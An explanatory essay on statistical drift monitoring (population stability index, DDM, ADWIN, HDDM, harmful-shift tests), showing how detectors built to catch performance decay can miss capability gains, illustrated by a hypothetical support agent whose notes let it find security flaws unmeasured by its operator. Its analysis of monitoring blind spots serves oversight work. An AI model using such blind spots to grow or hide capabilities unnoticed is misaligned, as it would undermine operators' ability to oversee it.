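# Why drift detectors built for performance degradation may miss capability gains

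## What drift monitoring measures, and what a capability gain is

Drift monitoring checks whether a deployed machine-learning system still operates under the conditions its builders tested it for. Its main tool is the drift detector, which compares recent data from the system with a reference and raises an alarm when the two differ enough. The reference is usually a window of earlier data, from training or from launch. Lenders monitor their credit models with the population stability index, which measures how far a distribution has moved, and hospitals and retailers run similar checks.

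Most of these methods assume a model that does one job and doesn't change after release. The usual concern is that conditions will change and the model will perform worse. But systems built on language models can also improve after release, for instance by keeping notes on past work, including at tasks their operator never scores. Whether a detector designed to catch decay would register such a gain depends on how it calculates drift and what data it receives.

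### Why operators monitor, and why they often lack the right answers

Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce everything that happens in real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives three reasons to keep measuring after release: to confirm that the system works reliably in practice, to track drift and unforeseen outputs, and to find unexpected consequences of using it in new contexts. The report counts any measurement of a deployed system as monitoring, so drift detection is only one part of it.

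*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, divides monitoring into verification, which checks whether the assumptions made during development still hold, and validation, which checks whether the model does its job. Drift detection falls under verification, and a drift alarm can be hard to interpret. In the review's example, a shop uses a model to predict which customers will leave, and page visits by younger users suddenly drop. The cause could be a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, a competitor's sale or a broken data feed. The statistical alarm is the same in all three cases, but the right response might be to wait, retrain the model or repair the feed.

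Comparing the system's outputs with the correct answers would be more direct, but those answers, called labels, often arrive late or never. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) notes that a bank may wait weeks for a chargeback to confirm that a payment was fraudulent. In lending and medical screening, some labels may never arrive. A lender that rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. The model's own decisions therefore remove some of the evidence needed to evaluate it, and a score computed on the remaining cases can be biased.

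*A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) shows the effect of label delay alone in a small experiment on an artificial stream of 100,000 instances, with abrupt changes after 25,000, 50,000 and 75,000. When labels arrived 10,000 instances late, drift was detected about 10,000 instances late too, and the classifier spent longer below 50% accuracy on a balanced two-class task, which is worse than chance. Many detectors therefore use no labels and monitor only the system's inputs or outputs.

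### Three things that can change

Some notation helps to keep the cases apart. Let X stand for the input, Y for the correct answer and f for the deployed system, so that f(x) is its output on a particular input x. P(X) describes how often each input occurs. P(Y|X) describes how likely each answer is to be the correct one, given the input. The accuracy of the system is then

accuracy = Σₓ P(x) · P(Y = f(x) | x)

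Accuracy is the probability that the system answers each input correctly, weighted by how often that input occurs and summed over all inputs. A change in any of these three components can change accuracy.

Input drift is a change in P(X), while concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) illustrates both with a filter that picks out property news for a reader looking for a flat. If the news site gets a new editor, the writing style changes but articles on houses stay relevant, so only the inputs have drifted. If the reader buys a house and starts planning holidays, the same article on holiday homes goes from irrelevant to relevant, which is concept drift. Some authors use "concept drift" for both cases, but the narrow sense is more useful for telling them apart.

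The remaining possibility is system change, in which f changes while P(X) and P(Y|X) stay the same. The classical definitions of drift don't cover this case because their formulas have no term for the deployed model. Gama and colleagues define drift as a difference in the joint distribution P(X,Y) between two points in time. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) opens by remarking that most models are "static, but the world is dynamic", and it adopts the same definition.

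This literature does consider changing models. The survey by Gama and colleagues is about learners that update themselves as labelled examples arrive. In that setting, though, the updates are meant to correct for drift, and nobody set out to detect the updates themselves.

For language-model systems, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a statistic that measures change in the system itself. It is the probability that two consecutive versions of a system choose different outcomes for the same request. Possible outcomes include answering, abstaining, escalating to a person and authorizing an action. They state that a nonzero value need not be a failure, since an update may improve outcomes. They also concede that the statistic misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. Because they estimate it on a fixed set of test requests, two versions that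 differ only on requests outside that set score zero.

Webb and colleagues describe an older measure by Bartlett and others with almost identical notation, the probability that f at one moment disagrees with f at the next. In that formula, f is the true relation between inputs and labels, so the measure captures a change in the world and does not depend on the deployed model.

### Drift as any change, and drift as decay

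Much practical writing treats drift as harmful by definition. Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What is Model Drift?* defines model drift as performance degrading because real-world data have changed. IBM's explainer *What is model drift?* (Holdsworth, Belcic and Stryker, 2024) also defines it as a degradation and gives "model decay" as a synonym. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) treats performance degradation and model drift as the same thing.

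Research on agents, meaning language models that act over many steps with tools, also treats drift as degradation. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) defines agent drift as the progressive degradation of behaviour and decisions over long interactions. One of its three forms is the emergence of unintended strategies, which by definition counts as degradation even if the strategies prove useful. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes memory drift as stored knowledge gradually departing from the truth.

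Other definitions of drift do not mention harm. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) defines drift as any change in the distribution that generates the data. It shows that this amounts to a statistical dependence between the data and the time of arrival, so there is no drift if knowing when an item arrived gives you no information about what it looks like. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) also counts any change in the joint distribution as drift.

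An engineer who understands drift as decay will probably set an alarm for falling scores but not for rising ones. Yet drift can make even an unchanged model more accurate. *How to Sustainably Monitor ML-Enabled Systems?* (2024) states that real concept drift always makes a model less accurate, but a case in Webb and colleagues can be turned into a counterexample. A factory makes two products in equal numbers, and 10% of each are defective. The factory then cuts one product's defect rate to 5%. P(Y|X) has changed, so this is concept drift in the narrow sense. The accuracy of a classifier that always predicts "no defect" rises from 90% to 92.5%.

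Hinder and colleagues warn that a method that monitors a model's errors can detect only changes that affect those errors, and that the link between errors and drift depends heavily on the model and the set-up. They consider such methods generally unsuitable for monitoring drift itself.

### Capability and behaviour

A capability gain is an increase in what a system can do, whether or not its everyday outputs show it. Behaviour is what the system produces in response to the requests it receives. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats a capability as a latent property that explains and predicts success across tasks. Evaluators cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from how the system performs on tasks of varying difficulty.

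A single success or failure does not establish whether a system has a capacity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows from cognitive science the distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion. A child who understands that other people can hold false beliefs may fail a test of that understanding because the wording of the question confuses her. A language model may fail a similar test because it cannot reply in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show the relevant competence.

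So a system's behaviour can change a great deal without any gain in capability. If an operator tells a chatbot to keep every reply under two sentences, nearly all its outputs change, but it can do nothing new. A system can also acquire an ability that no current request calls on, in which case its outputs stay the same.

A deployed system can gain capabilities in several ways. Its developer can train it further, it can store memory externally and consult it later, and its operator can give it better instructions or connect it to new tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Only further training changes the weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets. Abbas and colleagues see an advantage in external memory because an operator can correct or delete an item without retraining. But because memory can also grow without retraining, a record of model versions would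 not reflect that growth.

For monitoring, the relevant object is the whole deployed system. A tool or a better prompt sometimes only brings out what the model could already do, but the effect can be large. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the evaluation group METR found that on certain agentic tasks, differences in elicitation, the effort spent on drawing out a model's best performance, mattered much more than differences between model versions. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators to specify the conditions of a test, including tools, settings and computing budget, along with the model's version and parameters. If f covers all of that, then a system that can do something it could not do last month, because of a new tool, has gained a capability.

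### A support agent that learns too much

A hypothetical customer-support agent at a software company answers billing, account and technical questions. It writes a short note after each technical case it solves and consults these notes when a similar problem comes up. After some months, the notes describe in detail which parts of the company's software break, under what inputs and why. Together, the notes enable the agent to find security flaws in that software. No customer asks it to do this, and nobody at the company tests whether it can.

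All three kinds of change can occur here. If a price rise leads customers to ask many more billing questions, that is input drift. If the company shortens its refund period, the same question has a different right answer, which is concept drift. The growing notes are a system change, even though the model's weights stay the same.

The accuracy formula shows why the ordinary metrics are a poor guide to the gain. Suppose the agent gets 95% of billing questions and 60% of technical questions right, and each kind makes up half the traffic. Its overall accuracy is 77.5%. If the price rise pushes billing questions up to 80% of the traffic, accuracy climbs to 88%, even though the agent has gained no new ability. Requests to find a security flaw never arrive, so P(x) is zero for each of them and they add nothing to the sum. The agent could go from always failing such requests to always succeeding,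 and this would not change its accuracy on live traffic. The notes may well improve its technical answers too, and scoring those answers would reveal the improvement, but only as better support.

### Four questions for any detector

Whether a given detector could register the agent's new skill depends on four things:

1. What quantity does the detector compute?
2. Against what reference does it compare that quantity?
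3. In which direction does it raise an alarm?
4. On which tasks does it have data?

Two alarm rules from the review by Guan and colleagues show how far the answers can differ. When labels are available, their rule raises an alarm if

m(f; recent data) < m(f; validation data) − δ

Here m is a performance measure such as accuracy, the validation data are labelled examples that serve as a baseline, and δ is a margin the operator chooses. The rule assumes a fixed model, since the same f appears on both sides. It is also a one-sided test, so only a fall in performance can trigger the alarm. If the support agent scored 90% on billing questions at launch and the margin is five points, a score below 85% triggers the alarm, but a rise to 98% does not.

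When labels are missing, Guan and colleagues compare the distribution of recent outputs with that of an earlier period and raise an alarm when the distance between them exceeds a threshold. This rule might well raise an alarm as the agent's notes change its technical replies. But the distance measures only the size of the change, so an engineer cannot tell from the alarm whether the replies have improved or worsened. The outputs being compared are still replies to customers, and neither rule's data includes any example of the agent looking for a security flaw.

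## The population stability index in credit scoring

Lenders have compared distributions in this way for decades. The population stability index got its name from a 1994 book on credit scoring by E. M. Lewis, the earliest reference cited in *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023). Harold Jeffreys had already published the quantity itself by 1948 as a measure of the distance between two probability distributions.

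A lender uses the index to check a scorecard, a model that estimates an applicant's probability of default from facts such as income and number of credit cards. Scorecards are slow and expensive to build, so lenders like to use them for a long time. Labels are also slow to arrive. In an example from *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023), the lender must wait twelve months before it can compare defaults with its predictions.

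The index offers an earlier but weaker check by comparing today's applicants with those the lender used to build the scorecard. Many banking supervisors require the two groups to be similar for models that determine regulatory capital. According to Yurdakul's *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (2018), a high value at a bank may lead to an internal investigation or a Federal Reserve audit.

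The index has since spread beyond banking. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) reports that industrial tools for monitoring language models now use it as a standard test on categorical data. An operator could therefore plausibly apply it to the support agent.

### The formula and its cut-offs

To calculate the index, an analyst sorts the population into bins. A common choice for scorecards is ten bands of credit score, each holding a tenth of the applicants at the time of development. If qⱼ is the share of bin j in the reference window and Pⱼ is its share in recent data, then

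PSI = Σⱼ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

Both factors are positive when a bin's share has grown and negative when it has shrunk, so their product is never below zero. Changes in different bins therefore cannot cancel out, and the index is 0 only if every share is the same as before.

The index also does not show the direction of a change. Suppose the fifth of ten equal bands shrinks from 10% to 5% of applicants and the sixth grows from 10% to 15%. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) calculates an index of 0.055 for this case. The index would be the same if the fifth band grew and the sixth shrank, or if the five percentage points moved from the riskiest band to the safest. *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability* (Tom, 2022) criticises the index for treating every variable as a set of unordered categories, and notes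 that the number and boundaries of the bins can affect its value.

Lewis proposed the cut-offs that most practitioners still use. The lender need do nothing if the index is below 0.1, should investigate if it is between 0.1 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild the model if it is above 0.25. These cut-offs are conventions and vary somewhat. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper one at 0.2.

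The cut-offs also apply only when shares are entered as proportions. Lu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index*, entered percentages, which makes every index value 100 times larger. They compared the ages of US cancer patients in 2000 and 2016, obtained 2.96 and interpreted it as a significant difference. With proportions the value is about 0.03, well inside the "no action" range, although the share of patients in their sixties had risen from 25% to 30%. The index can therefore stay far below the first cut-off despite a change that epidemiologists would care about.

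### What the cut-offs leave out

The main statistical objection is that the cut-offs ignore sample size. Two samples from the same population will differ a little by chance, and small samples will differ more. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million samples of 50 borrowers in ten equal bands, with no change in the underlying population. The index reached 0.25, the cut-off for rebuilding the model, in 23.6% of them.

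They also simulated samples of 500 borrowers from a population whose true index was 0.1, and the sample index almost never reached 0.25. They count this as a failure too, but it is less damaging, since Lewis's scheme requires only an investigation at 0.1.

False alarms almost never occur at the sample sizes common in retail lending. Du Pisanie and Visagie simulated unchanged populations of 1,000 to 1,000,000 cases, a million times at each size, and the index never reached 0.1. With that much data, a threshold could be far lower and still produce few false alarms.

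Yurdakul and his co-author Joshua Naranjo worked out how much lower. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, states their result. If both samples come from the same distribution, with n cases in the reference window, m recent cases and r bins, then for large samples

(n · m / (n + m)) · PSI follows a chi-square distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom.

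An analyst can look up the chi-square value that chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time and solve for the index. For ten bins that value is 16.9. To be significant at that level, the index has to exceed 0.034 with 1,000 cases in each window, but only 0.00034 with 100,000 in each, which is about a three-hundredth of Lewis's first cut-off.

If the reference shares are fixed and known, the factor in front of the index is m. Ba calculates that, with five bins, using this factor when both windows are samples of equal size raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 31%.

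Potgieter and colleagues applied both sets of cut-offs to portfolios from a large South African lender, and the two sets sometimes led to opposite conclusions. In a portfolio of 50 borrowers, an index of 0.310 was high enough to require a rebuild under Lewis's cut-offs but required no action under the calibrated ones. In a portfolio of 10,000, an index of 0.0139 required no action under Lewis's cut-offs but was a clear alarm under the calibrated ones.

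### Inputs and scores

An analyst can apply the index to a scorecard's input attributes or to its output scores. In the notation used earlier, applying it to the attributes compares P(X) at two points in time and does not involve the deployed model f. Applying it to the scores compares the distribution of f(X), which depends on both the inputs and the model.

For a fixed scorecard the difference is modest, because scores can shift only if the applicants' attributes do. Neither version responds when only the right answers change. Du Pisanie and Visagie describe an economic downturn in which the same kinds of people apply but more of them default. The index stays the same because the share of applicants in each band does, so the lender needs other measures to detect the rise in defaults.

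When the system changes, a population stability index computed on inputs cannot respond until users start asking for different things. An index computed on outputs can respond immediately, but its value does not show whether the system has improved.

The support agent illustrates the problem. Suppose it resolves 70% of technical cases itself and passes 30% to a human colleague. As its notes accumulate, it learns to handle harder cases, and the split becomes 85% to 15%. The index on these outcomes is

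(0.85 − 0.70) · ln(0.85/0.70) + (0.15 − 0.30) · ln(0.15/0.30) ≈ 0.133

which is enough for an investigation under Lewis's cut-offs. But an agent that had merely become overconfident, and had stopped passing on cases it could not solve, would produce the same split and the same 0.133. So would an agent that went from 85/15 back to 70/30.

The output index can also stay at 0 when the agent really improves. For example, the agent may get better at choosing which 30% of cases to pass on while still passing on 30%. Abbas and colleagues recommend pairing their statistic for changes between versions with task-specific scoring of correctness. The same pairing would help an index on outputs, but only on tasks that somebody scores.

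### The support agent's requests

Suppose the operator applies the index to customers' requests. At launch, 50% concern billing, 30% accounts and 20% technical problems. Over the following months, the agent builds up its notes and, with them, its unmeasured skill at finding security flaws. If the proportions of requests stay the same, every difference Pⱼ − qⱼ is zero, so the index is 0 however much the agent improves.

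The index can move once customers react. Perhaps they notice that the agent gives good technical answers and bring it more technical problems, so that the mix becomes 40% billing, 30% accounts and 30% technical. Then

PSI = (0.40 − 0.50) · ln(0.40/0.50) + 0 + (0.30 − 0.20) · ln(0.30/0.20) ≈ 0.022 + 0 + 0.041 = 0.063

Technical requests have grown by half, but the index is still below 0.1. Even if the operator investigated, the index would not show that the agent caused the change, because a faulty software update that sent more customers to technical support could produce the same mix.

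A rare type of request can grow much faster without reaching the cut-off. Suppose one request in a thousand asks how to reproduce a crash, a question close to the agent's unmeasured skill, and that this share rises tenfold to 1%. The other types shrink in proportion, from 99.9% of the total to 99%. The index is

(0.01 − 0.001) · ln(0.01/0.001) + (0.99 − 0.999) · ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.0207 + 0.0001 = 0.021

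The logarithm is large, but the formula multiplies it by a change of less than one percentage point. The rare type would have to grow about thirtyfold, to 3% of all requests, to bring the index up to 0.1. A new use of the system would probably start as a rare type of request, where the usual cut-offs are least sensitive.

### When a bin is empty

If a type of request never occurred in the reference window, however, its reference share is zero, so the formula divides by zero and the index becomes infinite, as du Pisanie and colleagues point out. Taken literally, the index would respond to the first customer who asked the agent for a security flaw, provided that such requests had their own bin.

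In practice, analysts treat an infinite index as a numerical fault, with good reason. A request type that makes up 0.1% of traffic has a 37% chance of being absent from a reference window of 1,000 requests, so a type that appears new may only have been absent from the window by chance. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* shows how common empty bins can be. It compares 1,000 values from a bell curve with 50 to 1,000 values from a similar curve, sometimes shifted, and lets standard software choose the bins. Only 4 of 1,800 comparisons gave a computable index, because all the others had at least one empty bin.

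The usual remedies also remove the signal. Ba mentions two from industry practice: setting the offending term to zero and merging bins until none is empty. If the term is set to zero, the new type of request contributes nothing to the index. Merging can erase even a large shift. In an example from du Pisanie and Visagie, ten equal bands change to alternating shares of 5% and 15%, which gives an index of 0.275. If the analyst merges neighbouring bands into five, each still holds 20% and the index is 0. For the support agent, merging would probably put requests for security flaws under "technical". If they displaced other technical questions, the index would not change.

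The unstable population indicator smooths the index by adding a small constant to both shares inside the logarithm, which keeps the result finite even when a share is zero. Suppose each window holds 10,000 requests and the constant is 1/20,000, or one divided by the total number of requests. A new request type gives a value of about 0.053 if it accounts for 100 recent requests, and about 0.003 if it accounts for ten.

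Ba recommends a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays finite when a bin is empty. Its maximum is about 0.69, and a new type of request that makes up 1% of requests produces a value of about 0.0035.

An operator who wanted to keep the signal could log every request that fits no existing category and have someone read it. This method doesn't require an index, but it works only if a customer makes such a request.

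### Finer bins and calibrated thresholds

For shifts in what customers ask, the fault lies largely with the bins and cut-offs, which an operator can change, rather than with the index itself. The table compares the index in the three cases above with the threshold for a calibrated test at the 5% level, with equal numbers of requests in both windows.

| Change in requests | Index | Threshold at 1,000 requests per window | Threshold at 10,000 requests per window |
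|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix, more capable agent | 0 | 0.012 | 0.0012 |
| 50/30/20 to 40/30/30 | 0.063 | 0.012 | 0.0012 |
| Rare type from 0.1% to 1%, in a bin of its own | 0.021 | 0.016 | 0.0016 |

With 10,000 requests per window, both shifts in the mix are far above the threshold. With 1,000, the test would very probably catch the larger shift but may not reliably catch the shift in the rare type, because the reference window would contain about one such request on average and the chi-square approximation is unreliable with counts that low.

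The index also splits into one term per bin. Ba uses this kind of breakdown to find where a change comes from, as do Lu and colleagues. For the rare type, nearly all of the 0.021 comes from a single bin, so an analyst who looked at the separate terms would find that bin quickly.

Calibrated tests can become too sensitive with larger samples. South African lenders often work with 10,000 to 100,000 cases, and at 100,000 a calibrated test detects almost any shift. du Pisanie and Visagie simulated ten equal bands in which one fell from 10% to 9.5% and another rose to 10.5%. This shift gives an index of only 0.0005, yet the test detected it in 99.91% of samples even at the 1% level. They expect most practitioners to regard such a population as stable. A busy support desk probably sees larger swings after every product launch or holiday, so its operator would get alarms in most periods and soon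 learn to discount them. With 10,000 cases the same test would usually miss so small a shift, so calibrated thresholds are better suited to moderate volumes.

Some statisticians therefore test whether the distribution has shifted by more than a tolerable amount, rather than whether it has shifted at all. Potgieter and colleagues base such a test on a chi-square statistic. Du Pisanie and Visagie compare the largest relative change in any bin with a tolerance that the lender chooses, 20% in their example. By that measure, technical requests grew by 50% and the rare type by 900%, so both would easily exceed the tolerance.

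Small bins trigger this measure too easily, as du Pisanie and colleagues acknowledge. If a type of request averages ten per window, its count will differ from that average by more than 20% in about four windows out of ten by chance alone. Du Pisanie and Visagie recommend raising the threshold for smaller samples to allow for this, and a tenfold rise in requests would still stand out.

An operator with enough traffic could therefore catch the shifts that Lewis's cut-offs miss, as long as the relevant requests had their own bin. Tests on embeddings don't need a list of request types. But no choice of bins or threshold changes the result in the first row of the table, where the mix of requests stays the same. A calibrated test then raises an alarm by chance in about 5% of windows, whether or not the agent has learned to find security flaws.

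## Error-rate detectors and tests for harmful shifts

When an operator scores the agent's answers, the scores change as soon as the agent gets better or worse, even if customers keep making the same requests. Researchers have built drift detectors on such scores since the 1990s, but many raise an alarm only when errors rise. The designers had reasons for this choice, but an operator can easily make such a detector raise an alarm when errors fall instead.

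### The Drift Detection Method

Several software libraries include the Drift Detection Method, or DDM, which Gama, Medas and colleagues proposed in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004). They designed it for a model that keeps learning from a stream of examples. The model predicts each answer and then receives the correct one. After i examples, p is the share it has got wrong so far, and the standard deviation of that share is

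s = √(p(1 − p) / i)

which shrinks as examples accumulate. The detector stores the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It then compares each new sum with two levels:

- Warning level: p + s ≥ p_min + 2 · s_min
- Drift level: p + s ≥ p_min + 3 · s_min

Because s appears on both sides, p itself has to rise only about two standard deviations above its minimum to reach the drift level.

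At the warning level, the method starts storing new examples. If the error then falls, the method treats the warning as a false alarm. If the error instead reaches the drift level, the method replaces the old model with one trained only on the examples stored since the warning.

The rule is based on a premise from the theory of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning that, while the world is stable, a learner's error rate should fall as it sees more examples, towards the lowest rate that any model could achieve. A significant rise therefore suggests that the world has changed. A falling error rate is considered normal, so the method uses it only to lower the stored minimum. The support agent fits the premise well because it learns from its own notes, so its improvement counts as evidence that nothing has changed.

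Testing only for rising errors also suits the method's purpose, which is to choose training data. Rising errors may mean that old examples are making the model less accurate, but there is no obvious reason to discard data when errors fall.

Gama and colleagues tested the method on eight artificial datasets, with 1,000 examples between changes and three kinds of learner. In six of the datasets, each change swapped the positive and negative labels. On one of these six, a neural network finished with an error rate of 48.9% without the detector and 1.9% with it. A perceptron, a simple linear model, benefited much less, and on three datasets it did slightly worse with the detector. On census data from a single point in time, where the right answers should be stable, the method never raised an alarm. The experiments included no changes that would make a trained model more accurate, but the formula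 shows that such a change would not trigger an alarm.

### An alarm for the loss of a gain

Suppose the support agent gets 20% of its first 1,000 scored requests wrong. Then s is about 0.0126, and the drift level is 0.20 + 3 × 0.0126 ≈ 0.238. The agent's notes then begin to help, and it gets only 200 of the next 3,000 wrong, or 6.7%. After 4,000 requests, the cumulative error rate is 10%, s is about 0.0047, and the drift level has dropped to 0.114. The detector has raised no alarm, although the error rate on new requests has fallen by two-thirds.

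Then somebody deletes the notes, and the agent goes back to getting 20% of requests wrong. After k more requests,

p = (400 + 0.2k) / (4,000 + k)

If errors arrive at a steady rate, p + s reaches the warning level after about 200 more requests and the drift level after about 420.

| Scored requests so far | p | p + s | Drift level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20.0% | 0.213 | 0.238 | No alarm |
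| 4,000 | 10.0% | 0.105 | 0.114 | No alarm |
| 4,200 | 10.5% | 0.109 | 0.114 | Warning |
| 4,422 | 11.0% | 0.114 | 0.114 | Drift alarm |

At that point the agent performs as well as it did at launch, when the same error rate raised no alarm. The operator learns that the agent has lost a gain without having been alerted to it when it occurred. The fall in p_min from 0.20 to 0.10 was evidence of the gain, but the method sets no threshold on p_min itself.

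The detector may also miss a partial loss. If the error rate on new requests rose from 6.7% to only 11%, p would rise towards 11% while the drift level stayed at 11.4%, so the detector would probably never raise an alarm.

### Two-sided detectors and their default settings

Other error-rate detectors respond to change in both directions. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent values, cuts it at many different points and compares the average before each cut with the average after it. It signals a change when the absolute difference between the two averages exceeds a threshold, according to *skmultiflow.drift_detection.ADWIN*, a documentation page for scikit-multiflow, a Python library for data streams. ADWIN then drops the older data.

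Because the test uses the absolute difference between the two averages, a fall in errors counts as much as a rise. In the example above, the error rate was 20% in the first 1,000 requests and 6.7% in the next 3,000, a difference of almost ten standard errors. A two-sided test would very probably have responded long before the 4,000th request. The alarm doesn't show the direction of the change, so the operator has to compare the two averages to find out whether the agent has improved.

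A third method, HDDM, takes its thresholds from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded values is likely to stray from its expected value. HDDM has one-sided and two-sided forms, and the default varies by library. CapyMOA's *HDDMAverage* defaults to the two-sided form and describes the one-sided form as detecting only performance degradation. scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.HDDM_A* also monitors both directions by default. Frouros' *HDDMAConfig* defaults to the one-sided form, and MathWorks' MATLAB implementation defaults to "greater", with "less" and "unequal" as alternatives. An engineer who switches libraries and keeps the default settings could therefore lose the alarm for improvement.

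According to the documentation of the Python library Menelaus, detectors that use correct answers typically signal drift when performance decreases. One of its detectors, STEPD, computes the absolute difference between accuracy on the last 30 examples and accuracy before them, which grows with a gain as well as a loss. STEPD ignores gains only because it also requires recent accuracy to be the lower of the two. Another, EDDM, measures how many examples lie between one error and the next. Improvement spreads the errors out and raises the stored maximum, but EDDM signals drift only when the errors move closer together again, as in the DDM example.

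| Detector | Documentation | What raises an alarm by default |
|---|---|---|
| DDM | Menelaus, scikit-multiflow | Rising error |
| STEPD | Menelaus | Falling accuracy |
| EDDM | Menelaus | Errors closer together |
| HDDM | Frouros, MathWorks | Rising average |
| HDDM | CapyMOA, scikit-multiflow | Change in either direction |
| ADWIN | scikit-multiflow | Change in either direction |

MathWorks's version of DDM can also look for a fall in the error rate, if users set it to "less" instead of "greater".

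The direction also depends on how the user codes the data. A one-sided detector that looks for a rising average warns of decay if 1 stands for an error, but of improvement if 1 stands for a correct answer. The scikit-multiflow page *skmultiflow.drift_detection.DDM* codes errors as 1, and a comment in its example code announces a simulated increase in the error rate. However, the code then sets 501 consecutive values to 0, which stands for a correct answer, so the simulated error rate drops from about 50% to zero and later returns to 50%. DDM can respond only to the later rise because it cannot respond to a drop in the error rate.

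### A test that treats improvement as benign

DDM is one-sided because of a premise about learning, whereas Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use a one-sided test to avoid needless alarms. Many tests raise an alarm for any shift in the data, including shifts that don't hurt performance. They argue that such alarms can cause delays and make a model much more expensive to deploy, since someone has to investigate or retrain. They therefore test only whether the model has become worse by more than a tolerable amount.

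They measure performance by risk, the expected loss:

R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here ℓ is any bounded score of how bad an answer is. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is simply the error rate. Let R_S be the risk under the reference conditions, R_T the risk in deployment and ε the tolerance, for example five percentage points. The test chooses between two hypotheses:

- H₀: R_T ≤ R_S + ε
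- H₁: R_T > R_S + ε

Neither risk is known exactly, so the test works with bounds. From labelled reference data it computes U, an upper bound on R_S, which has a probability of at most δ_S of being too low. As labelled examples arrive from deployment, it keeps updating L, a lower bound on R_T. It raises an alarm as soon as

L > U + ε

L has to be valid at every step at once, which is difficult to achieve. An ordinary 90% bound has a 90% chance of being right at a single step chosen in advance, but an operator who recomputes it after every request gives it many chances to be wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with sequences of up to 1,000 random values and a target error rate of 10%. Under continuous checking, the error rate of a standard bound soon exceeded the target, while that of a "time-uniform" bound, designed for this purpose, stayed within it. The probability that a time-uniform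 bound is ever wrong is at most δ_T.

If H₀ is true and both bounds hold, L cannot exceed U + ε. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to fail, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T, however long the test runs.

A fall in risk satisfies H₀, and Podkopaev and Ramdas explicitly treat such shifts as benign. The test's limit on false alarms therefore also limits its chance of detecting a gain in accuracy. If δ_S and δ_T add up to 5%, the probability that the test ever raises an alarm for an agent that has only improved is at most 5%. It is usually far smaller, because the bounds would have to be wrong by the size of the improvement plus the tolerance.

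One of their simulations includes a gain of this kind. They take a classifier that is optimal when 25% of cases are positive and vary that share from 10% to 90%. Their formula gives an error rate of 12.7% at the original share, about 30% when 90% of cases are positive, and 8.7% when only 10% are. Both shifts change the population, but only the one that raises the error rate can count as harmful.

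The approach works well for its purpose. In a test on handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas blurred some images, drew zigzag lines over others and moved the digit in others. Only the last change consistently raised the error rate by more than their tolerance of ten points, although it is arguably the mildest to a human eye. A detector that compared only the images could not have identified which change was harmful.

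### Fixed references and averages since launch

This test compares current risk with the risk measured before deployment, whereas DDM compares current performance with the best so far. When the support agent's error rate falls to 6.7% and then rises back to 20%, DDM raises an alarm at the increase. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas very probably raises none, because the error rate was also 20% at launch, so the agent's operator would be alerted to neither the improvement nor the decline.

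A gain can even delay the alarm for a later failure. When conditions change over time, the test tracks the average risk since monitoring began. Suppose the reference error rate is 20% and the tolerance is five points, so the average must pass 25% before the test can raise an alarm. The agent runs at 6.7% errors for 3,000 requests, then breaks and gets 35% wrong. The average passes 25% only 5,500 requests after the break. If the agent had stayed at 20% during the first 3,000 requests, this would have taken 1,500. Uncertainty in the bounds delays the alarm further in both cases.

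Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a variant that avoids this problem. It starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any of them does, so the more recent tests exclude earlier successes. Its guarantee is weaker because it may eventually raise a false alarm, although the average wait for one is at least 1/δ steps, where δ is the error probability of each test.

### Tests with few labels or none

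The test needs correct answers, which often arrive late or never. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with a second model that estimates the first model's error from the input alone. Other methods estimate accuracy from the first model's own confidence.

The second model may predict errors poorly. In experiments on tabular data such as house prices and bicycle rentals, it explained less than 30% of the variation in the true errors. Amoukou and colleagues therefore use it only to sort cases. On labelled reference data, they choose a threshold above which at most 20% of cases have low errors. In deployment, they track the share of cases above the threshold, subtract the share they expect to be wrongly flagged, and raise an alarm if a lower bound on the remainder exceeds the reference level by more than the tolerance.

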